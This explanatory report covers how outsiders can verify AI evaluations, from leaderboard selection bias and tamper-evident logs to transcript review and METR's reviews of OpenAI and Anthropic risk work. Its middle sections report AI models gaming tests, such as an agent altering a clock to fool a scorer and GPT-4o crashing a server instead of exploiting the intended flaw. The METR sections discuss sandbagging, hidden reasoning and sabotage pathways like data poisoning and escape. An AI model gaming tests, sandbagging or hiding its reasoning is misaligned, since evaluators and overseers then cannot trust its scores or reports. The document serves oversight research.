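LMArena is right that a gap of 17 points between identical copies is ordinary noise, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company exploits that noise when it picks the highest of several scores. The intervals in the experiment were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the higher of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high. The highest of 27 would score about 22 points too high. More votes would reduce both figures, which makes LMArena's estimate of 11 points believable for a model with 3,000 votes. The much larger gains in the simulation are harder to interpret. When variants differ in quality, picking the best gives users a better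 model, and only the part of its lead that came from luck is a bias.

The two sides also disagree about whether the testing policy was "unstated". LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. That month LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, published a version that limited the leaderboard to publicly released models. But LMArena also promised that a future version would explicitly state that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not. Willison was disappointed that LMArena defended itself by pointing out that it published only the released model's score. A company can follow that rule and still test dozens of models, release the top one and leave everybody else unaware of the rest.

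Some of the rules have changed since. By September 2025, LMArena had written into its policy that providers may test several variants, and it kept a public list of retired models. It also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release. The operator is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy adds a way to list a model shortly before its public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

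New votes should remove most of the effect of luck on a first score. But a provider can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares the private results only with the provider. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on retracting scores and a published limit on private variants, but the policy contains neither. Leaderboard readers still don't know how many variants a company tried.

### Fixing the plan and the report

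A developer can prevent much of this by committing in writing, before the first run, to which model it will test, how many times, how it will score runs that crash or cheat, and what result would count as too dangerous. The choice of how to score cheating alone changed METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. If a developer announces such a rule after seeing the results, a reviewer can't tell whether it was chosen because of the result it produced.

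A developer that wants to keep its plan private for a while can publish a hash of it, which is a short string computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. When the developer later discloses the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document is the same.

Even if the date is early, the developer may already have tried the test in private, so the reviewer should compare the date with the earliest run in the logs and ask about trial runs. The threshold may also be a bad one, since a developer can set it years ahead at a danger level that no model would ever reach. Outsiders can't judge thresholds that a developer keeps unpublished, as OpenAI has done.

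Reporting standards address a different gap, the details that a developer overlooked or chose to leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out such a standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three reports from spring 2025, all of which predated the standard, with its criteria, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

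A checklist makes omissions easy to spot, and a reviewer can send the unmet criteria back to the developer as questions. But the score measures only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for describing in detail runs that never happened, or for honestly describing a test that was too easy to be informative.

### Logs that reveal changes

To find out whether anyone has edited a record, the reviewer needs something to compare it with. One method is to arrange the hashes of all the records in a Merkle tree. A program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one value is left, called the root. For four records,

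root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

where H is the hash function and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the records. An outside organisation, the witness, keeps a copy of the root. If somebody later changes one character of the third record, h₃ changes, and so does the root, which no longer matches the witness's copy. The reviewer doesn't need the whole log to check one record. In a log of 1,024 records, ten other hashes are enough. Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote a record, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them.

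These methods can't detect a record that was false when it was logged, or a run that was never logged. A developer could do ten runs without logging them and record only the eleventh. A logging program that writes a numbered entry at the start of every run, before anybody knows the result, helps only if staff have no other way to launch runs.

### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use hardware to vouch for the run itself. Their method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. They designed it for a developer that won't share its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and an auditor that won't share its test questions. It works as follows:

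1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image and creates a public key and a secret key.
2. The hardware signs a statement of which image is running and what the public key is. The developer and the auditor check this statement.
3. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor its test code and questions, so that only this environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the test and outputs one overall result.
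5. It publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to that result.

Users can later get similar evidence that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested. This would reveal a switch like that between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. If every result goes into a public log, readers can also count how many variants a developer submitted, although the count wouldn't show whether the developer had practiced on a leaked copy of the test.

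Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they had to compress to fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the seal and $0.12 on the graphics processor, so it cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the cost without the seal. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

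The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two perform equally well. Even if the compressed model gets a low certified score on a dangerous task, the full model might score higher. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the test on several vendors' hardware reduces that dependence, but then a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

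Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a trusted vendor. They are a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains. In many such systems, the prover writes the statement as a circuit C of arithmetic operations, with a public input x and a secret input w, and proves that it knows a w for which

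C(x, w) = 0

For an evaluation, x could contain the questions, the claimed score and a hash of the weights, and w would be the weights. The circuit would output zero only if the weights match the hash and the model they define gets the claimed score on the questions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed a method of this kind that lets a developer prove that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public inputs.

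Such proofs take far more computing than the run they certify, and Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower. If the inputs are public, a developer could also train its model on the questions beforehand, and the proof would still be valid.

A proof that a computation took place doesn't show that the test was a good one. GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on CyberSecEval 2 understated what the model could do with a better scaffold, and even a flawless proof that the test produced that score would not have corrected this.

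### Grades of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records by who could have altered them without anyone noticing. Each step up in grade makes one more kind of alteration detectable.

| Grade | Source of the record | Alteration it can newly reveal | Alteration that can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | Any |
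| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent to its own account | Rewriting by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a hashed log, with a root that an outsider holds | Rewriting after the record entered the log | Invention of a record before it entered the log |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or, as it matures, provable computation | Invention before the record entered the log | A break-in to the secure hardware or its signing system |

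In the paper's example, an agent matches invoices to orders and flags suspicious ones. If an operator later rewrites the log to remove a flag, an auditor who has only the agent's report or the provider's logs can't detect the change. At grade 2, the altered log no longer matches the root that the outsider holds.

A review gets the grade of the weakest record that its conclusion depends on, and anything less than a provider's log counts as grade 0. By that rule, transcripts that a developer exports from its own servers are grade 1, and a developer's answers to an assurance checklist are grade 0. Such evidence may still be true. The low grade means only that the reviewer could not tell from the record itself if it were false.

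Grade 2 is enough for a reviewer who worries only about staff tidying up logs afterwards, but one who thinks the developer might fabricate whole runs needs at least grade 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often audits would catch four types of fault, using assumed rather than measured detection rates. Grades 2 and 3 gave identical results because none of the four faults involved inventing a record before logging it. When Ghanem and Al-Bander added that fault, every audit below grade 3 missed it.

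Even the top grade doesn't guarantee a complete record. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements by Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, on a register of 3,413 public online addresses. The company excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its size limit. A hash of such a file is correct, and a witness could vouch for it, but it covers only the beginning of the content. The same could happen to a long transcript if the logging program has a size limit.

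Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Without this information, they would let a reviewer draw conclusions only about what the record covers, whatever its grade.

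## Re-analysing results and reading transcripts

Once a reviewer has accounted for missing runs and knows who could have altered the rest, the next step is to examine the contents of the remaining runs. Many different sets of runs can produce the same score. From the raw outputs (the system's answers, the grader's decision on each, and the transcripts), a reviewer can learn how a score came about and sometimes discover that it is wrong.

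### What a score leaves out

Suppose an agent tries each of 50 customer service tasks five times and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. It may succeed every time on 30 tasks and never on the other 20, or three times out of five on every task. An airline could give the first agent those 30 tasks, but it could never rely on the second for anything. To tell them apart, evaluators use pass^k, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks:

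pass^k = (1/T) · Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, cᵢ is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With five attempts and k = 5, a task counts only if all five attempts succeeded. The first agent scores 60% and the second scores 0%. A reviewer who has only the average can't calculate either score.

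Raw outputs can also narrow a margin of error. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and one gets 60 right and the other 68. From the totals alone, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 ± 13 points, so the models might be equally good. If the individual answers show that the models differed on only ten questions, and that the second got nine of those right, the interval narrows to about 8 ± 6 points, and the second model is probably better.

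A reviewer who doubts the grading rule can apply another one to the same answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases where this mattered. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

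Some recorded failures are refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found many such cases when its staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In some cybersecurity runs the model abruptly ended the evaluation, and in others it stopped engaging with the task. Graders count both as failures. If a model succeeds at 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails at 50 and refuses 20, its score is 30%. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 37.5%, and if it had completed the tasks it refused, its score would have been 50%. The transcripts show which 20 tasks the model refused, but they don't show how it would have done on them. This gap matters for a claim about misuse, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

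### False data in clinical trials

One of the few measurements of how much raw data can add to a summary comes from medicine. In 2021 John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported on 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them he had individual patient data, typically a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 67 of these trials (44%) contained false data. For the other 373 he had only the summary figures in the manuscript, and he judged that 6 (2%) contained false data.

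Carlisle labelled a trial with false data a "zombie" if he thought it fatally flawed. He gave this label to 40 of the 153 trials with patient data (26%) and 3 of the 373 without. Other papers report his results differently. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* gives 44% as the share of all submitted trials with false data, but the share across all 526 was 14%. It also describes the 26% as entirely fabricated, which is narrower than Carlisle's category. *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* gives the share of zombies as 30% to 40%.

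The gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect which trials Carlisle asked about, because he demanded patient data from many authors but not all. If he tended to ask when a manuscript already looked suspicious, or when it came from a place where earlier trials had turned out to be false, then the trials with patient data were more likely to contain false data in the first place. If false data were equally common in both groups, he missed about 158 trials with false data because he had only summaries. At the other extreme, almost all the trials with false data were among those he asked about, and the spreadsheets mostly confirmed what he suspected. A cleaner study would have the same person judge every trial twice, before and after seeing the patient data.

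The journal later moved closer to such a design. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the journal's editors requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial they sent to peer review. Under such a policy, suspicion doesn't affect whom the editors ask at that stage, although authors can still decline.

Summary statistics can expose fraud too. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the patient characteristics one researcher reported were very unlikely to have come from random assignment, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. But a block of rows copied from one group of patients to another is visible only in the spreadsheet of individual patient data. Such data probably helped Carlisle a good deal, though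 nobody can say exactly how much. A reviewer of AI systems who requests transcripts only for surprising scores will also have difficulty generalising from them.

### Finding broken tasks

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. They searched runs from 13 models on its 50 tasks for tasks that almost no agent passed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these tasks to write a step-by-step rubric for labelling transcripts. Two AI models applied the rubric, and then people checked every task.

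Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key included something the airline's policy forbade or omitted something the policy required. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average pass^5 score was 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks, compared with 20.8% on the full set.

The score doubled almost entirely because removing the 25 faulty tasks halved the total. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 passes, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 amounts to 10, so the faulty tasks had contributed only about 0.4 of a pass. However, the rubric covered only runs that the grader had marked as failures, so it would have missed a fault that let a wrong answer pass. The new score therefore corrects mainly for unfair failures.

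Reading transcripts can show that a score should be discarded. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, producing 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for specified behaviour. They found that a scaffold from τ-Bench's official repository gave agents worked examples taken from the test itself, so they discarded all the results from runs with that scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

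On three other benchmarks, agents hit at least one obstacle in their surroundings, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues caution that an agent might still have failed for another reason without the obstacle, so these failures can't all be assumed unfair. Finding out would require restarting the runs from that point with the obstacle removed. The results also depend on what the rubric counts as an obstacle. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, it flagged certain runs that ended without a final answer, which partly explains why it flagged 56% of failures but only 2% of successes.

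### Looking for cheating

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. An AI tool flagged possible cases, and people confirmed every successful cheating attempt that CAISI reported.

| Test | Shortcut that worked | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Finding the solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
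| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software repairs | Reading the fix in a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the automatic checks without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 attacks on software with a known flaw | Causing the required damage without using that flaw | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, on several tasks |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding, which was all the grader checked.

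These shortcuts hardly changed the SWE-bench scores. Each model had one attempt per task, so counting o4-mini's five cases as failures would lower its score by one percentage point. Failed attempts at shortcuts were far more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Reviewers can ignore failed attempts when correcting a score, but should count them when studying how a model behaves.

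An agent that comes across an answer doesn't necessarily use it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight AssistantBench runs in which an agent reached a published answer, but in some of them the agent went on to solve the task without using that answer.

AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model. Asking the models was no substitute for reading what they did, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and their chain of thought often didn't mention it.

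AISI's rates are lower bounds because the AI model that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. Missed cases would not change the finding that every model tried.

Sharing transcripts lets outsiders find problems that the evaluator overlooked. CAISI learned from transcripts that other evaluators had posted that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting was correct.

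### How accurate the reader is

A person or AI model reading transcripts makes errors, as any measuring instrument does. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the reader correctly leaves unflagged, and the clean transcripts it does flag are false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Precision is the easiest to measure, because someone only has to check whether each flag is correct. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flags for each of three rubrics and found precision of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00. A reader can have perfect precision while missing 99 cases in 100. The study did not measure how many cases the reader missed, because that would have meant searching long transcripts for things nobody had flagged.

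Measuring sensitivity requires transcripts whose correct labels are already known. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found that 1,676 contained a behaviour that could distort an evaluation and 1,014 did not. METR then had AI readers score the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10 for reward hacking and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

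The table compares the best of those readers with three attempts to find the faulty τ-Bench tasks, judged against Kirgis and colleagues' manual check. The false alarm rates for τ-Bench are calculated from their published counts.

| Reader | What it looked for | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI reader on MALT | Reward hacking | 87% | 5% |
| Best AI reader on MALT | Sandbagging | 78% | 5% |
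| GPT-5 | Faulty τ-Bench tasks | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Faulty τ-Bench tasks | 96% | 36% |
| A team at Amazon, by hand | Faulty τ-Bench tasks | 80% | 16% |

The AI readers in the τ-Bench study caught nearly all the faulty tasks, but they also flagged a third to a half of the sound ones. The two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so some of the AI readers' apparent errors may reflect doubt about which tasks are faulty.

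The MALT figures are probably too favourable for a reviewer who wants to catch a model that is hiding something. The dataset includes only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a sensitivity of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. METR found these examples through odd scores, keyword searches and AI classifiers, so any that none of these methods can detect are missing. For sandbagging, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. METR acknowledges that the results are often obvious. It warns that skilled sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case no single transcript would reveal it.

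AI readers can miss obvious cases too. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time, and described this in a comment as a trick. OpenAI's o4-mini read the transcript, gave it a cheating score of 0 out of 10 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

The reader's accuracy also depends on what the developer shares. When METR hid the chain of thought, detection of reward hacking hardly changed, but detection of sandbagging got worse. Reward hacking usually leaves traces in the code, whereas a decision to underperform may appear only in the reasoning. CAISI's reader gave fewer false alarms once it had the intended solution to each task. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors.

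Even a good reader produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain reward hacking, and the reader matches the best result on MALT. It would catch 87 of the 100 cases and flag 495 of the 9,900 clean transcripts. Only about 15% of the flagged transcripts would contain reward hacking, so someone has to check them. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of around 5% during an evaluation.

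Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using an AI to read transcripts only replaces one evaluation problem with another, because someone must now evaluate the AI reader. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible, but a reviewer still needs to know the AI reader's sensitivity, because any rate the reviewer reports depends on it.

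### When the reader finds nothing

Suppose a reader searches n transcripts for a behaviour and finds no cases. Let p be the true rate of the behaviour and s the reader's sensitivity. The chance that a given transcript contains the behaviour and the reader catches it is p · s. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding nothing in all of them is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, an empty search would be even less likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

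upper bound ≈ 3 / (n · s)

With 3,000 transcripts and a sensitivity of 0.8, the bound is 3 / 2,400, or 0.125%. It would be 0.1% with a perfect reader and 0.25% with a sensitivity of 0.4. Kapoor and colleagues found all 31 flags correct for the rubric, but by the same formula, up to about 3/31, or 10%, of its flags could still be wrong.

Related runs weaken the bound. The 3,000 transcripts may come from 100 tasks with 30 runs each, and the behaviour may depend on the task. CAISI found such a dependence on CVE-Bench, where several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. In the extreme case, a task triggers the behaviour in every run or in none, so the reviewer has only 100 independent observations. The reader has 30 chances to notice the behaviour in each task that triggers it, and will almost certainly catch it at least once. Sensitivity therefore hardly matters, and the bound is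 about 3/100, or 3%, which is 24 times as high as before.

For cases in between, survey statisticians divide n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 transcripts are worth about 770 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 0.5%. A reviewer who has found no cases can't estimate ρ for the behaviour in question and has to borrow a value from a similar one. If there is no good basis for choosing one, it is safer to report the bound per task.

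The bound also applies only to the kind of use the transcripts came from. Three thousand software tests provide no bound for medical advice, and because of evaluation awareness they may not provide one for real software work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids the problem of evaluation awareness by using 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions from a public dataset, but the people in that dataset may not be typical users.

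Sensitivity is usually the weakest part of the calculation. A reviewer can estimate it by hiding known cases among the transcripts. If the reader catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.94. Using the lower end raises the bound only modestly, from 0.125% to about 0.18%. A mismatch between the planted cases and the real behaviour is a much more serious problem. If the reader never recognises tampering with the clock, its sensitivity to that behaviour is zero, and no number of transcripts can bound how often it happens.

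### Correcting a rate for the reader's errors

When the reader does flag transcripts, missed cases make the apparent rate too low and false alarms make it too high. If the true rate is p, the sensitivity is s and the specificity is c, then on average the share of transcripts that the reader flags is

apparent rate = p · s + (1 − p) · (1 − c)

and solving for p gives

p = (apparent rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

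With an apparent rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8%. In 10,000 transcripts, this means about 385 real cases. The reader misses 77 of them and flags the other 308, along with 192 false alarms, for a total of 500 flags.

Small errors in specificity matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. The table holds the apparent rate at 5% and the sensitivity at 0.8.

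| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.0% |

The last row uses the false alarm rate at which METR reported its results on MALT. If a reader with that rate flagged 5% of transcripts, the reviewer would have no evidence that the behaviour had occurred.

Specificity can change from one set of transcripts to another. CAISI's reader gave many false alarms on hacking puzzles, where the designers hide answers in unusual places, until CAISI supplied the intended solutions. Specificity measured on ordinary software tasks would have been too high for those puzzles, which would have made the corrected rate too high as well. The proportions in a test dataset also don't show the true rate. METR says that the frequency of reward hacking in MALT is not meaningful because METR had deliberately looked for examples.

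Related runs widen the margin of error here too. With 10,000 independent transcripts, the corrected rate is 3.8%, plus or minus about 0.5 points from sampling error. If the transcripts come in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the margin is about 1.1 points. Neither margin includes uncertainty about the reader's accuracy.

A reviewer doesn't need to know the specificity if people check every flag. In the example, they would confirm 308 of the 500, and dividing 308 by 10,000 × 0.8 gives 3.8% again. The reviewer still has to estimate the sensitivity, and can do so from the same transcripts by having people read a random sample of those without a flag. These 9,500 transcripts include 77 missed cases, so a sample of 500 would contain about four. If people find exactly four, the total number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 195, which puts the sensitivity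 between 61% and 94%. Reading 500 long transcripts is a lot of work for such a wide range, which helps to explain why evaluators report precision more often than sensitivity.

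## Reviewing a developer's experiments and risk report

An accurate rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to establish that a model is safe to release. The developer also has to argue that its tests were demanding enough and that the results will hold when the model is in use, and a reviewer has to judge whether that argument is sound. METR did this for OpenAI's experiments on one model in 2025, and for three of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

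METR's reviews of risk reports follow roughly the same steps. Its staff map the argument from the conclusion down to the evidence and mark the claims that the conclusion requires. They ask for non-public evidence behind those claims, send an assurance checklist and, if the developer agrees, interview employees. They then check what the developer wants to redact, grade each disagreement by whether it could change the conclusion, and publish. A review of experiments is narrower, but it can start while the developer can still change them.

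### The gpt-oss experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download (an open-weight model). OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards later, and attackers can train it further to stop it refusing requests or to improve its dangerous skills. So before the release, OpenAI's staff did this training themselves, in experiments they called malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether the model could reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, as defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

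OpenAI asked outsiders to review these experiments because few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the training. Review was a reasonable choice for an upper-bound claim, because OpenAI would have learned little about a capable attacker from low scores obtained by a team with weaker methods.

METR first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft results and the transcripts came from an earlier model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned in this way. METR and other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI allowed the reviewers to make only recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether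 OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that OpenAI used to measure how well a model detects errors. OpenAI's o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A fault in this test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as High. OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had made models look better than they were, and ran all the models again. It also added training data closer to the test, using biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

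METR also wanted to know which failures were refusals and which reflected a lack of ability. OpenAI published results for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing. For one test, OpenAI showed how the score changed with more computation.

By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, and the difference may be an urgent request that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes this decision holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Both answers can be true if the thresholds are only one input to the decision,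 but METR could not check how OpenAI used them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. METR's review makes it more believable that OpenAI tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities. But METR couldn't confirm that the results fell below the threshold, because it never saw the threshold.

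### Mapping the argument

In its pilot report of summer 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine pathways to such an outcome, including poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's computers. For each pathway it described mitigating factors. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

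1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that remain stable across interactions.

METR rated the conclusions, the pathways and the general claims separately. For each, it judged whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It criticised Anthropic for not making clear which evidence mattered most, and asked it to identify the results that would change the conclusion if they turned out differently. When a developer doesn't identify these results, the reviewer has to.

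The third claim depends indirectly on how the model was rewarded in training. Anthropic supported the claim with an alignment assessment, but a model that recognised the tests could have behaved well only during them. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the model would have had to plan the deception without writing down its reasoning, which it can't do on complex tasks if the second claim is right. But if training had penalised the model for writing about bad intentions, it might have learned to leave them out of its chain of thought, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about its goals.

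METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. It also thought recognising a test might be simple enough to do the same way, and so fall outside Anthropic's claim about complex tasks. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but it still considered the scenario unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

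### The assurance checklist

The documents a developer shares may not mention how it rewarded the chain of thought, so METR covered this and similar assumptions in the assurance checklist for the pilot review. The table paraphrases some of the checklist's statements.

| Statement for Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced a dangerous capability | Tests would understate what the model could do if someone restored the capability |
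| METR knew of every surprising feature that affected the model's dangerous capabilities, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies | Tests without the feature would understate the risk |
| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens | It could reason about complex matters without leaving a trace |
| Training had not penalised the chain of thought for containing reasoning about deception, sandbagging or reward hacking | The model might have learned to leave such reasoning out |
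| Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, despite monitoring that should have detected it | Low scores might be deliberate |
| Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of dangerous autonomous capabilities | METR might have failed to ask about something important |

METR introduced the checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in summer 2025. In that case it had also run the model itself, but running a model doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Outsiders can check little of this. Sato, commenting for METR, said it had redacted some details and wording of the GPT-5 checklist without affecting its conclusions. For the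 Anthropic review, METR published the statements but could not publish the answers.

In one of its first answers to METR, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Because this evidence came from Anthropic, METR might never have learned of the problem if Anthropic had repeated its first answer.

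METR also tried to check the answers against what individual employees believed. It asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its staff, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then got permission to hold structured, one-to-one interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person. That person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers, but this is weak evidence. If one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would have a 90% chance of missing it.

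For other claims, METR could check only whether Anthropic's account was consistent. The argument that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over Claude Sonnet 3.7 relied partly on Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. Anthropic explained how it had made these estimates and whether the model's final score on a coding benchmark matched a projection from early in training, but METR could not verify the estimates directly. METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risk.

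### Redactions and grades

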